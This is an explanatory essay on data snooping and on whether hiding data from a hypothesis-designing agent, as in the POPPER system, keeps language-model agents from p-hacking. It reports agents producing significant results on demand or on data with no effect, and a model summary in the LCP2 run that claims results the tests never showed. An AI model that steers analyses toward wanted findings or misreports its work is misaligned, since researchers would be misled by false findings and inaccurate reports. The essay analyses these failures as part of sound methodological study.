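# Information barriers between hypothesis design and data access, and whether they stop automated agents from data snooping

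## What is data snooping, and why do automated agents make it easier?

Data snooping means using the same data both to choose a hypothesis or test and to judge it, without correcting for the choice. A chance pattern can then pass for a finding, because the analyst picked the test after seeing something of how it would come out. The problem is much older than artificial intelligence. *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) compares it to a newsletter scam. The swindler tells half of a large mailing list that the stock market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then repeats this each week with only the people who got the correct prediction. After several months, a fairly large group has seen only correct forecasts, and some of them might pay for more.

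Language-model agents that analyse data can do this kind of searching in minutes. One proposed safeguard is an information barrier, which is a rule or technical limit that keeps whoever designs a test from seeing the data it will run on.

### What a p-value promises

Suppose a public library wants to know whether text-message reminders reduce late returns. It sends reminders to a random 100 of 200 borrowers, and 18 of them return a book late, compared with 32 of the other 100. The reminders may have worked, or more of the careless borrowers may have ended up in the second group by chance.

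The null hypothesis is that there is no effect or relationship of the kind the test looks for. Here, that means reminders make no difference to lateness. If that is true, the labels "reminder" and "no reminder" are arbitrary, and the library can shuffle them among the 200 borrowers thousands of times and count how often a gap of 14 or more appears in either direction. That happens in about 3% of shuffles, so the p-value is about 0.03. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value more generally as the probability that the chosen test statistic (here, the gap) would be at least as large as its observed value if every assumption behind the calculation were correct, including the null hypothesis. So if the null hypothesis is true and the analyst fixed the test in advance, the p-value falls at or below any level t with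 probability at most t.

This property lets the library control its errors. Before looking at any results, it picks a cut-off, conventionally 0.05, and it rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below that cut-off. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type-I error, or false positive, and the cut-off caps its probability at 5%. Power is the probability that a procedure detects a real effect. If reminders truly cut late returns from 30% to 20%, a trial of this size would detect the difference only about a third of the time, while one with 400 borrowers in each group would detect it about nine times in ten. A low false-positive rate means little without some power, since a library that never rejected anything would never commit a Type-I error.

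Interpreting a p-value requires assuming that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. Greenland and colleagues state this assumption, but most textbooks don't. A p-value can be small because the null hypothesis is false or because somebody selected it for being small, and the p-value alone doesn't show which.

### The arithmetic of looking many times

How much does selection matter? Bland (2004), in *Multiple significance tests and the Bonferroni correction*, works through the standard calculation. A test of one true null hypothesis at the 5% level correctly finds nothing with probability 0.95. Two independent tests both find nothing with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. For 20 independent tests, the probability of at least one false positive is

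1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.36 = 0.64.

So an analyst who runs 20 tests where nothing is going on is more likely than not to find something "significant", and should expect one such result on average. Twenty is not many. A library with five branches that sorts its borrowers into four age bands already has 20 subgroups in which to look for an effect of reminders. (The 64% is exact only for independent tests. Tests of several outcomes on the same people are usually correlated, which makes a run with no false positives somewhat likelier than the formula suggests.)

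Bland also describes a 1980 exercise in which Lee and colleagues randomly assigned 1,073 past heart patients, using their records, to two "treatments" that did not exist. Survival did not differ significantly between the groups overall. The researchers then divided the patients by number of diseased vessels and by whether the heart contracted normally, and found a significant difference among those with three diseased vessels and abnormal contraction. Those were the sickest patients, so a doctor could easily have explained the result by saying that the better treatment helps most where the need is greatest. With six subgroups, the chance of at least one such false positive is about 26%.

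### Snooping with and without intent

The most blatant form of snooping is p-hacking, which means running many analyses on one dataset and reporting only the significant ones. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018), who named the practice, recall that many researchers they knew, themselves included, readily admitted to dropping outcomes, conditions or participants to reach significance. Everyone considered this a minor offence, but the three changed their minds after running simulations. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) reports simulations using 15,000 random samples with no real effect. The simulated researcher could choose between two outcome measures, add ten observations per group if the first result was not significant, control for gender or not, and drop one of three conditions or not. Each option alone raised the false-positive rate from 5% to between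 7.7% and 12.6%, and all four together raised it to 60.7%. The paper also reports a real experiment in which 20 students heard either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track and then gave their birth dates. After adjusting for the age of each student's father, the analysis produced the impossible result that hearing the Beatles song made students nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040).

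Hypothesising after the results are known, or HARKing, means presenting a hypothesis that one's results suggested as if one had held it beforehand (Kerr, 1998, *HARKing*). A library that noticed text messages had an effect only among teenagers, and then wrote that it had expected teenagers to respond best, would be HARKing even if it had run very few tests.

Neither term fits an analyst who runs a single test in good faith and reports it accurately, but Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that such an analyst can have the same problem. They write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is the set of analysis choices: which cases to exclude, how to code the variables, what to control for, which comparison to make. If the analyst settles φ beforehand, the p-value is valid. Someone who fishes computes T for many values of φ and keeps the best result. In a third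 case, T(y; φ(y)), the analyst computes only one test, but the choices depend on the data. Gelman and Loken imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a maths problem depending on whether it is set in health care or the military. If the predicted pattern appears only among men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological; if it appears only among women, the researcher can say that women are more sensitive to context. In either case, one test seems the obvious one to run, and the researcher doesn't feel that they chose it.

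A p-value describes what would happen across other datasets that chance could have produced, so it depends on what the analyst would have done with those datasets. A test that nobody ran can therefore invalidate the one that somebody did. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives the example of an analyst studying the minimum wage who could test for an employment effect among teenagers or among adults, and picks whichever group shows the larger response. If there is no effect in either group, and the two estimates are independent and equally precise, the larger response always has the smaller p-value. The false-positive probability is then 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, almost double the nominal 5%, even though the analyst ran only one test.

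Choosing only one analysis for the data at hand does not answer Gelman and Loken's objection, though the researchers they criticise tend to offer this defence. Those researchers would have to maintain that they would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked like, which Gelman and Loken would find implausible. Gelman and Loken's best evidence is a pair of studies, published in the same journal in the same year, on how women's behaviour varies over the menstrual cycle. One compared days 6–14 with all other days, and the other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. Both found statistically significant results. The studies show that researchers could choose between different comparisons, though not that either team let the data decide. The damage from letting the data decide is worst in small, noisy studies, and Gelman and Loken grant that it would be small where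 effects are large and measurements precise.

### What changes when an agent does the analysis

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, write and run code on a computer, and revise its work based on the output. In the typical research use that Gunsilius and colleagues describe, the researcher puts the data in a folder, states a question and perhaps a method, and starts the agent. The agent then inspects the data, writes code, runs preliminary analyses, revises them and reports an estimate. Some researchers specify the design closely, while others just ask for something interesting. In either case, the agent usually has a lot of information about the data before it chooses a hypothesis, so the forking-paths problem arises almost by default. This can happen even if nobody intends to search for a good result, though frontier agents asked for a compelling finding do often report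 significant results on simulated data with no effects.

Such use is already common in some fields. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, conducted in February and March. It found that 81% had tried generative AI in their research and 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. Among economists, 39% used one that often, compared with 6% in public health. The sample is not representative. Anthropic, which sells a coding agent, recruited people for a study that offered access to it, which probably raised the numbers. But the question covered only command-line tools, and adoption has had most of a year to grow since the survey. I suspect the true share is now higher than 20%, at least in economics.

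Time used to limit how many analyses a researcher could try. Running 100 versions of a regression took a human analyst days, and Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that this limit kept the number of plausible analyses low enough for peer review to handle. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had agents fit 100 statistical models each, in ten rounds of ten, and then choose one to report. Each run took roughly 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, or less than two cents per model.

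Fa and Culjak add that quick iteration helps less in science than in software. A programmer's agent runs each new version against tests, and wrong programs fail. An agent that reanalyses a fixed dataset gets no new measurements, so extra iterations mostly add to the number of defensible explanations. In a small demonstration, they gave two agents the same US health survey data and told one to find that higher vitamin D is associated with less depression, and the other to find no relationship. Both succeeded, with p-values of 0.0006 and 0.855. Because the agents were told what to find, this is evidence of how much the conclusion can vary with the choice of analysis, but little evidence of what an agent would do unprompted.

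Readers of the final report are unlikely to notice any of this. Miao and colleagues gave reviewers the level of detail in a typical publication. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of 160 reported analyses. Three-person panels of human experts reviewed a subsample of 40 and passed 78% by majority. Yet agents with opposite assigned beliefs had reached conflicting conclusions from the same data. The individual analyses were mostly fine, but the reviewers did not see the unreported models. An agent's search can be logged in full, unlike a human analyst's passing thoughts, but the log helps only if someone keeps and publishes it.

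### What an agent can see

Keeping an agent away from "the data" could mean several different things. Suppose the library stores its records in a table called loans, with six rows:

| loan_id | branch | borrower_age | reminder | days_late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | 34 | yes | 0 |
| 2 | North | 16 | no | 5 |
| 3 | South | 71 | yes | 0 |
| 4 | South | 15 | yes | 2 |
| 5 | North | 45 | no | 0 |
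| 6 | South | 17 | no | 9 |

An agent could have access to any of the following:

| Level of access | What it contains for this table |
|---|---|
| Schema | The table name, the five column names and their data types (whole number, text, yes/no) |
| Further metadata | A note that days_late counts days past the due date; the number of rows; the age range, 15 to 71; perhaps an example row |
| Summary statistics | Average days late: 0.7 with a reminder, 4.7 without |
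| Raw data | All six rows |

The schema is the names of a database's tables and columns, with their data types. Metadata is a broader term for any information about a dataset short of the full data, including the schema. It overlaps with summary statistics, which are numbers computed from the rows. Data catalogues routinely list row counts and age ranges as metadata, for example, though both are computed from the rows. These differences matter for snooping because an agent that has seen the two averages can work out which way the result of a test of reminders will lean, while one that has seen only the schema can tell just that such a test is possible.

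Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, base a safeguard on this difference. Their system, POPPER, divides the work between two language-model agents. A design agent proposes which test to run, and an execution agent, which has the data, writes the analysis code and returns a p-value. The design agent has what they call "metadata-only access", which means it sees row and column names and any short text descriptions, but no raw data or summary statistics.

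## Why would hiding the data from the designer help?

A designer who can't see the data can't choose a test based on its result. If the choice of test is independent of the chance variation in the data, the false-positive rate stays at or below the significance cut-off, whatever the designer knows or wants. The proof is short for a single test, but a sequence of tests needs further assumptions.

### The argument for a single test

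Suppose the library has a list of tests it could run: the effect of reminders among all borrowers, among teenagers, at the North branch, and so on. Call the test that the design agent picks S, and write p_s for the p-value that a particular test s would give on the library's data. Suppose also that reminders do nothing, so every null hypothesis on the list is true, and that each test is valid if the library fixes it in advance. This means P(p_s ≤ α) ≤ α, where α is the cut-off, such as 0.05. The probability of a false positive is then a sum over the tests the agent might pick:

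P(reject) = Σ P(S = s) · P(p_s ≤ α | S = s).

The vertical bar means "given that". So far this holds for any agent, because it only sorts the false positives by which test produced them. But if S is independent of the data, knowing which test the agent picked doesn't change the probability that the test comes out significant. The condition drops out:

P(reject) = Σ P(S = s) · P(p_s ≤ α) ≤ α · Σ P(S = s) = α.

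The agent's overall false-positive rate is a weighted average of the rates for each test. Each of those is at most α, so the average can't exceed α, whatever the weights. An agent that picks the teenage test 70% of the time and the North branch test 30% of the time has a false-positive rate of at most 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.05. The same limit applies to an agent told to get a significant result by any means, because it can't see the data when it chooses a test.

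The agent can know the subject well and still choose its hypothesis independently of the data. It might know from trials at other libraries that teenagers respond well to text messages. That helps it predict whether reminders work, but not which 100 of the 200 borrowers were randomly assigned to the reminder group, and the probabilities in the formula come from that random assignment. So a well-informed designer can find more real effects without raising the false-positive rate above α.

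Suppose the agent instead sees two independent p-values, one for teenagers and one for adults, and picks the smaller, as in the minimum-wage example. The extra false positives come from the conditional probabilities in the formula, not the weights, since the agent still picks each test half the time. In 4.875% of datasets, the teenage p-value is both below 0.05 and smaller than the adult one. The agent picks the teenage test in 50% of datasets, so the probability of a significant result when it picks that test is 0.04875 / 0.5, or 9.75%, instead of 5%.

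Much less information than a p-value can do similar damage. Suppose the agent learns only that late returns were lower in the reminder group, so it proposes a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in that direction. If the gap had gone the other way, it would have proposed the opposite test. Each test has a 5% false-positive rate if fixed in advance, but because the agent always picks the one that matches the observed direction, the overall rate doubles to about 10%. This is a good reason to withhold summary statistics as well as the rows.

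Huang and colleagues state two requirements for POPPER that match the steps of this argument. First, the choice of test may depend on metadata and on data the system has already used, but not on the samples in datasets it has yet to use. Second, every test the agent might choose must be valid if fixed in advance. The first requirement is mostly met automatically if someone collects the data after the design stage. POPPER's experiments used an existing database, so someone had to enforce that requirement. Huang and colleagues say that showing the design agent only table schemas is enough to do so.

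Hiding the data from the designer makes it easier for a reader to judge whether a p-value is valid. The reader can ask what the designer had access to, which is much easier to answer than what the designer would have done with different data. Hiding the data isn't strictly necessary, because the p-value would also be valid if an agent looked at the data and then chose exactly the test it would have chosen anyway. But a reader has little means of checking that it did, and Gelman and Loken found this defence implausible when human researchers offered it.

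### Does evidence count for more if the hypothesis came first?

Philosophers have argued about a more general version of this question since the 19th century. They say a hypothesis accommodates data if someone designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without being designed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance, and so must be true. Mill thought such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and found it strange that scientific thinkers would put any weight on them.

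John Maynard Keynes sided with Mill in 1921 and tried to explain why Whewell's view seems right. People who propose a hypothesis before testing it usually have some reason for it, such as earlier results or a theory. Keynes argued that this reason adds to the support from the new data, and that observers wrongly credit the timing. If the hypothesis was just a guess, he thought, proposing it before the test adds nothing to its value.

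Karl Popper, whose principle of falsification inspired the POPPER system, valued prediction for a different reason. He complained that the followers of Marx and Freud could always adjust their explanations to fit whatever had happened, so their theories never risked being wrong. He thought a scientific theory has to take that risk. But he didn't think surviving a test made a theory probable, because he thought no evidence could. His view therefore supports committing to a hypothesis early, but not Whewell's conclusion.

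Evidence can support a theory even if it was known before the theory was proposed. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein produced general relativity, which explains it, and by the usual account he didn't use the oddity in building the theory. It seems wrong to discount this evidence because of its date. Elie Zahar and John Worrall therefore proposed that evidence is "use-novel" for a theory, and so can count in its favor, if nobody built the theory to fit it. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall (2014) explicitly denies that the time-order of theory and evidence affects how strongly the evidence confirms the theory. On this view, an information barrier around an existing database can still be useful, even though the records may be decades older than the hypothesis, because it keeps the designer from fitting the hypothesis to them.

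In Worrall's own example, the wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light, so a physicist works it out from the pattern of light and dark bands in an experiment. The pattern then supports the claim that sodium light has that wavelength, but only if there is separate evidence that light is a wave. The pattern can't also be that separate evidence, because the physicist used it to work out the wavelength. Similarly, if the library looks through the data, sees that reminders seem to work among teenagers, and chooses "teenagers" as the group that responds, the same data are poor evidence that any group responds.

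A serious objection to all of this is that whether data support a hypothesis seems to depend only on how the two are related, not on who thought of the hypothesis or when. Jarrett Leplin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, can't see how a theorist's hopes, knowledge or intentions could affect the standing of the theory. Accommodation, which means building a hypothesis to fit data already in hand, is also plainly harmless in some cases. *State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus, 2013) recounts an example from *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004), in which Marsha measures her desk, gets 150 centimetres, and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. She built the hypothesis to fit the measurement, and nobody thinks she should have guessed the width first.

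The usual reply is that the history of a hypothesis has no weight of its own but is evidence about something that does. In a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, two people each give the same list of 100 coin tosses. One of them watched the first 99 tosses, wrote them down and guessed the last. The other wrote the whole list before anyone tossed the coin, and the first 99 entries have turned out to be right. The lists and the evidence are identical, yet it would be odd to trust both people equally about toss 100. The first person copied the 99 results, so getting them right doesn't show any ability to predict. The second person very probably has some method that works, because the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹.

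Marc Lange's variation supports this reading. If the 99 tosses had strictly alternated between heads and tails, there would be little reason to prefer the second person's forecast, because anyone could see the pattern and continue it. The history of a forecast matters less when we can directly observe what that history would otherwise be evidence for.

Hitchcock and Sober apply the idea to fitting models. A curve that passes through every data point overfits, meaning that it follows the random error in the measurements and will do worse on new data than a simpler curve. In their example, Penny forms a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before proposing hers. If a reader can inspect both theories and score each for its fit, with a penalty for every adjustable parameter, it doesn't matter who saw which data. If the reader can't do that,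 Penny's success is some evidence that she didn't overfit, and there is no such evidence for Annie. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when nothing in it guards against overfitting, whereas Marsha has very little room to overfit because she uses a tape measure.

A reader who gets one significant p-value from an agent can usually see the test but not the rule that selected it. A reader who knew the rule could correct for it, for example by requiring a p-value below 0.05 / 20 if the agent had picked the best of 20 tests. The data the designer saw matter because they limit which rules could have selected the test. Philosophers call the general position weak predictivism. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, describes views of this kind as widely accepted, whereas the claim that prediction is intrinsically better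 has been widely criticized.

The case for a barrier doesn't depend on predictivism, even in its weak form. Mill and Keynes asked how strongly given data support a given hypothesis, whereas a false-positive rate is a property of a whole procedure, including the choice of test. Someone who agrees with Keynes about evidence can still accept that picking the smaller of two p-values raises the false-positive rate.

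Keynes's point does matter in practice, though, because a barrier limits how often true null hypotheses get rejected but not the share of reported findings that are false. That share also depends on how many of the hypotheses are true. Suppose 1 in 10 of a designer's hypotheses is true and the tests detect 80% of real effects. Out of 1,000 tests at the 5% level, about 80 are true findings and 45 are false positives, so 36% of the findings are false. If only 1 in 100 hypotheses is true, there are 8 true findings and about 50 false ones, so 86% are false. The barrier works equally well in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from what the designer knew beforehand.

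Dellsén also gives an argument in favor of fitting hypotheses to existing data. A scientist who does this had no motive to doctor the data to suit the hypothesis, while one who has already announced a prediction might. Knowing that a hypothesis was fitted to the data is therefore a small reason to trust the data. This seems right, and it matters for systems like POPPER, where the execution agent receives the hypothesis before it accesses the data. Hiding the data from the designer does not prevent the execution agent from manipulating them.

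### What happened when human researchers committed in advance?

Preregistration is the closest thing to a barrier with a long record among human researchers. Researchers publicly record what they will test, and sometimes how, before they see the outcomes. This is weaker than a barrier because it relies on a time-stamped promise and does not physically stop anyone from looking early. Physicists who practise blind analysis, by contrast, hide the result from themselves until they have fixed the method.

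*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. All of the later trials were registered before publication, which meant declaring their main outcome in advance, while none of the earlier ones were.

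The comparison can't establish that registration exposed a lot of false positives. All the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible for the difference. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design doesn't allow causal conclusions, but they could make some rival explanations less likely. For instance, about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%), so tougher comparison treatments probably don't explain the difference. It could still be due to improvements in ordinary heart care, which leave less for a new treatment to add, or to the NHLBI's greater involvement in running the trials. The list of trials also suggests that investigators changed what they measured. Many of the earlier trials looked at blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of arteries, while most of the later ones counted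 deaths, heart attacks and similar events, which are generally harder to change.

The size of the drop is a reason to doubt that selection alone caused it. If none of the earlier treatments worked, a trial with one fixed outcome would show a significant benefit about 2.5% of the time. To reach 57% by selection alone, investigators would have needed about 33 independent outcomes per trial to choose from. Some selection is plausible, but a good part of the 57% probably reflected real benefits.

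A comparison within the later trials is more informative about snooping, because it doesn't compare trials from different periods. Of the 25 registered trials, 12 reported a significant positive result on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. Almost half could perhaps have reported a success if their investigators had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards. In 7 of the 30 earlier trials, the publication never identified a main outcome. These counts show that investigators had the opportunity to select a favorable outcome, but not how many did. Some of the 12 secondary results may also be real effects.

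Economics allows a comparison within a single period. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) gathered 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles reporting randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. They counted 83 of the articles as preregistered, 44 with a pre-analysis plan and 39 without. A pre-analysis plan is a separate document that sets out the hypotheses and how the researchers will test them.

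The main method was to count results just either side of the 5% significance threshold. Without selection there should be no jump at the threshold, so a surplus on the significant side suggests that researchers or journals favoured significant results. Preregistration alone made no detectable difference. The share of these borderline results that were significant was 2 percentage points lower in preregistered trials, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.449). Estimates of publication bias were also nearly identical. A significant result was about 1.65 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one if the trial was preregistered, and 1.67 times as likely if it wasn't.

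Preregistered trials with a detailed plan showed weaker signs of bias toward significant results than those without one. The share of borderline results that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower in trials with a plan. Significant results in these trials were 1.38 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones, compared with 2.09 times in trials without a plan.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Brodeur and colleagues call their analysis of plans exploratory because they hadn't preregistered it. The difference appears at the 5% threshold but not at the 10% one. Researchers also chose whether to write a plan, and careful researchers may be more likely to write one. The biggest problem is that trials with a plan did not differ significantly from trials with no registration at all. If plans reduce p-hacking, trials with plans should also show less of it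 than unregistered trials, unless the unregistered ones differ in other ways, which Brodeur and colleagues think is possible. Randomised trials in economics also show relatively little p-hacking to begin with, so plans had little room to reduce it.

Still, there are clear reasons why registration alone would do little. Many of the entries were too vague to constrain anyone, listing "health outcomes", for example, instead of the incidence of cardiac arrest. About a third of the estimates in preregistered articles concerned outcomes that the registration didn't describe. Many researchers also registered late. Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as preregistered if it was registered before it ended, and only 29 of the 83 were registered before they began.

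In the one-test argument, the formula applies only if S settles every analysis choice, because someone with the data can still make any choice that S leaves open. A vague registration therefore doesn't determine S, and neither does a vague proposal from a design agent. If the agent proposes only that the library should "test whether reminders affect lateness", then the execution agent, which can see the data, has to decide whether lateness means days late or any late return, and whether to leave out borrowers who never opened the message.

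## How does a system that designs tests from table schemas work?

POPPER's design agent has to propose a test more specific than "test whether reminders affect lateness". Huang and colleagues released the system in February 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. They built it for broad hypotheses that no single test can settle, such as "Gene A regulates phenotype B". The user supplies the hypothesis and a limit on the false-positive rate, and POPPER decides whether the data validate the hypothesis.

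The design agent looks for sub-hypotheses, which are measurable implications that one test can check. If the library's broad hypothesis were that reminders make borrowers more careful, one sub-hypothesis might be that reminded borrowers return fewer books late, and another that they renew more loans before the due date.

### One round, step by step

Each round starts with a prompt that gives the design agent the main hypothesis, a description of the available tables, the tests from earlier rounds with their p-values, and a list of failed proposals to avoid. The agent replies with a description of a new test, a null sub-hypothesis, and an alternative. The prompt stresses that if the main hypothesis is false, the null sub-hypothesis has to be true. Otherwise, a significant result could have nothing to do with the main hypothesis.

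The agent then checks its own draft against that condition, asks whether the test repeats an earlier one and whether the tables can support it, and revises the draft until it finds no more problems. In one published run, the hypothesis was that the gene LCP2 regulates interleukin-2 (IL-2), a protein immune cells use to signal to each other. The agent first proposed checking whether the LCP2 protein physically binds to IL-2 or related proteins. It dropped this idea because a gene can regulate IL-2 without this binding, and instead proposed checking whether the two genes are active in the same tissues.

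That was the wrong reason to drop the test. Regulation without contact would make the test miss a real effect, but the condition in the prompt is meant to prevent false positives, which would come from contact without regulation. The agent gave the correct reason a round later, when it considered a similar test.

Next, a relevance checker, also a language model call, scores how strongly the draft bears on the main hypothesis, from 0.1 to 1.0. In the published runs, drafts that scored 0.8 went ahead and those that scored 0.6 went back to the design agent.

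The execution agent receives the approved test and can run Python on the full tables. It usually works in a loop, writing code, reading the output and deciding what to do next, until it can report a p-value. It often chooses the statistical method itself, based on how the data are distributed. The agent can try again if its code crashes.

The last step is arithmetic and needs no language model. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, and multiplies it by the e-values from any earlier tests. Huang and colleagues limit false positives to 10%, so POPPER declares the main hypothesis validated if the product reaches 10. Otherwise, it begins another round, up to a total of three or five tests depending on the data collection.

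Finally, a language model writes a summary for the user, which can be wrong even if the arithmetic is right. In the LCP2 run, the execution agent never carried out the first test, and the second found no contact between LCP2 and any of the IL-2-related proteins it checked. The model still wrote that the first test had shown a "strong correlation" and the second "significant physical interactions", so the p-values are a more reliable guide than the summary.

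### Who sees what

Huang and colleagues show the design agent only table schemas and short descriptions so that the evidence from each round stays valid given everything the system has already used. In the slides *POPPER*, Jin (2025), one of the system's designers, calls this "controlling information flow" and adds that no raw data from one round goes into the next. The design agent does, however, see the p-values from earlier rounds.

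Based on the published prompts and algorithm, the three agents have access to the following:

| Information | Design agent | Relevance checker | Execution agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main hypothesis | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Table and column names | Yes | No | Yes |
| Current proposed test | Writes it | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier tests and their p-values | Yes | No | No |
| Full data | No | No | Yes |

The prompts depart from the stated rule in one way, by also showing the design agent an example row from each table.

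Only the execution agent has a coding environment, so the design agent sees only what the surrounding program puts in its prompt, and this limit is the barrier. Both agents can use the same model. The released software package, *POPPER* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), takes a single model name for the whole system and gives that model a different prompt for each role.

The barrier also doesn't apply to whoever writes the main hypothesis. Users can point the POPPER package at a folder of their own files and enter any hypothesis. Suppose the library's director has already noticed in the loans table that reminded teenagers return their books on time, and enters this as the hypothesis. The design agent can propose the obvious test without seeing any rows, and the test will probably come out significant even if the pattern is due to chance. The director snooped before POPPER started, and the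 schema-only rule can't detect or correct for that.

### The data behind the demonstrations

Huang and colleagues tried POPPER on two collections of data. The first, TargetVal, combines 22 biological tables with about 85 million records. Its sources include GTEx, which measures how active genes are in different human tissues; the GWAS Catalog, which lists genetic variants associated with diseases and other traits; and BioGRID, which records interactions between genes or proteins. Each hypothesis is that a particular gene regulates either IL-2 or interferon-gamma, another immune signalling protein. They decided which hypotheses were true using a separate laboratory experiment that altered the activity of genes in human immune cells.

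The second collection comes from DiscoveryBench, a benchmark for data-driven research. After removing duplicates, Huang and colleagues had 86 hypotheses from sociology, biology, the humanities, economics, engineering and research on science itself. Each comes from published research and has its own data. One is that people used more hatchets and swords but fewer daggers from 1700 BCE onwards.

TargetVal is the better model of a barrier that covers the whole process, because a laboratory experiment identified its true hypotheses separately from the tables. The design agent has 22 tables to choose from, so it could easily test selectively if it saw the data. In DiscoveryBench, the researchers who wrote a hypothesis had probably seen the relevant data first. That doesn't matter much for measuring whether POPPER can recover known findings, but a user who tested a new hypothesis on the data that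 suggested it would have the library director's problem.

Both collections consist of existing data, a limitation that Fa and Culjak also note. Huang and colleagues say that cost and time kept them from running new laboratory experiments, which might have made the statistical conditions easier to meet.

### A worked example: ZAP70 and interleukin-2

Huang and colleagues illustrate the design process with the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates IL-2 production. The design agent proposed four tests of this hypothesis.

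In the first round, the system proposed checking whether the ZAP70 protein physically interacts with proteins in the IL-2 pathway. The p-value was 1.0, so the test gave no support to the hypothesis. The system then proposed using GTEx to check whether ZAP70 is more active in tissues where IL-2 pathway genes are more active, and the p-value was 0.0088.

The agent's third proposal was to check whether genetic variants that change ZAP70's activity are also associated with changes in the IL-2 pathway in immune cells, but this test returned no p-value. Its fourth was to check whether people with rare variants that alter the ZAP70 protein itself differ in immune traits related to IL-2. The p-value was 0.00047, which was low enough for POPPER to stop and validate the hypothesis.

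The published totals fit a rule in which each p-value p contributes a factor of 0.5/√p. A p-value of 1 therefore halves the total, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and smaller p-values increase it. The total after the fourth round depends on how the failed test counts:

| Round | p-value | Factor | Total if the failed test counts as p = 1 | Total if the failed test adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
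| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 3 | None | 0.5 or 1 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 0.00047 | 23.06 | 30.7 | 61.5 |

Huang and colleagues report a final total of 30.78, which matches the first version, allowing for rounding in the p-values. But their printed algorithm follows the second version. When a test fails to run, the algorithm adds it to the list of failed proposals and leaves the total unchanged, which would give a final total of about 61.5.

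The LCP2 run suggests an explanation. Its execution agent printed a shortened list of the genes in GTEx, didn't see LCP2 or IL-2, and wrongly concluded that the table lacked them (in the fourth round, it found 54 entries for LCP2 in the same table). It then reported a p-value of 1, which it called the default for a test it couldn't perform. POPPER treated this like any other result and halved the total. The same thing may have happened in the third round for ZAP70.

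Both totals for ZAP70 are well above 10, so the mismatch doesn't change the verdict. It would if the total were 15 without the failed test and 7.5 with it. Counting a failure as p = 1 is safer because it gives a factor of 0.5, the smallest that any p-value can produce, so a failed test never counts for more than it would have if it had run. Leaving the failure out is equivalent to a factor of 1, which is more than the test would have contributed with any p-value above 0.25. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that ignoring failures can invalidate the e-value if failure is related to what the result would have been. They say this isn't an issue if nobody could have carried out the plan.

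The printed algorithm also differs from the published runs in counting rejected drafts towards the maximum number of tests, which is five for TargetVal. In a run on the gene GRAP2, three completed tests brought the total to 9.91, just short of 10, and a fourth brought it to 20.94. The relevance checker had rejected two drafts by then, so the printed algorithm would have stopped at 9.91 and failed to validate a hypothesis that Huang and colleagues classify as true. Stopping earlier would not have produced more false positives, but a version of POPPER rebuilt from the printed algorithm would probably have less statistical power.

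One of the two rejected drafts proposed using GTEx to check whether GRAP2's activity tracks that of IL-2 pathway genes across tissues. A nearly identical test went ahead for ZAP70 in the second round. The checker gave the GRAP2 version 0.6 and described it as only an indirect measure of regulation. So a language model's fairly arbitrary judgement can decide whether a test runs, although the model doesn't see the data when it makes that judgement.

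### Later systems with looser rules

A designer that can't see the data will sometimes propose tests that the data can't support, or miss patterns that would have suggested a better hypothesis. Some later systems accept more risk of snooping to avoid these problems.

*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes a system that, like POPPER, divides the work between an agent that generates hypotheses and an agent that analyses data. Both agents receive a description of the dataset that includes the number of non-empty entries in each column, a statistical summary and randomly selected rows. The stated aim is to help the first agent propose "data-plausible hypotheses" and the second choose suitable analyses. Unlike POPPER's division, this one does not keep the first agent from fitting its hypotheses to the data.

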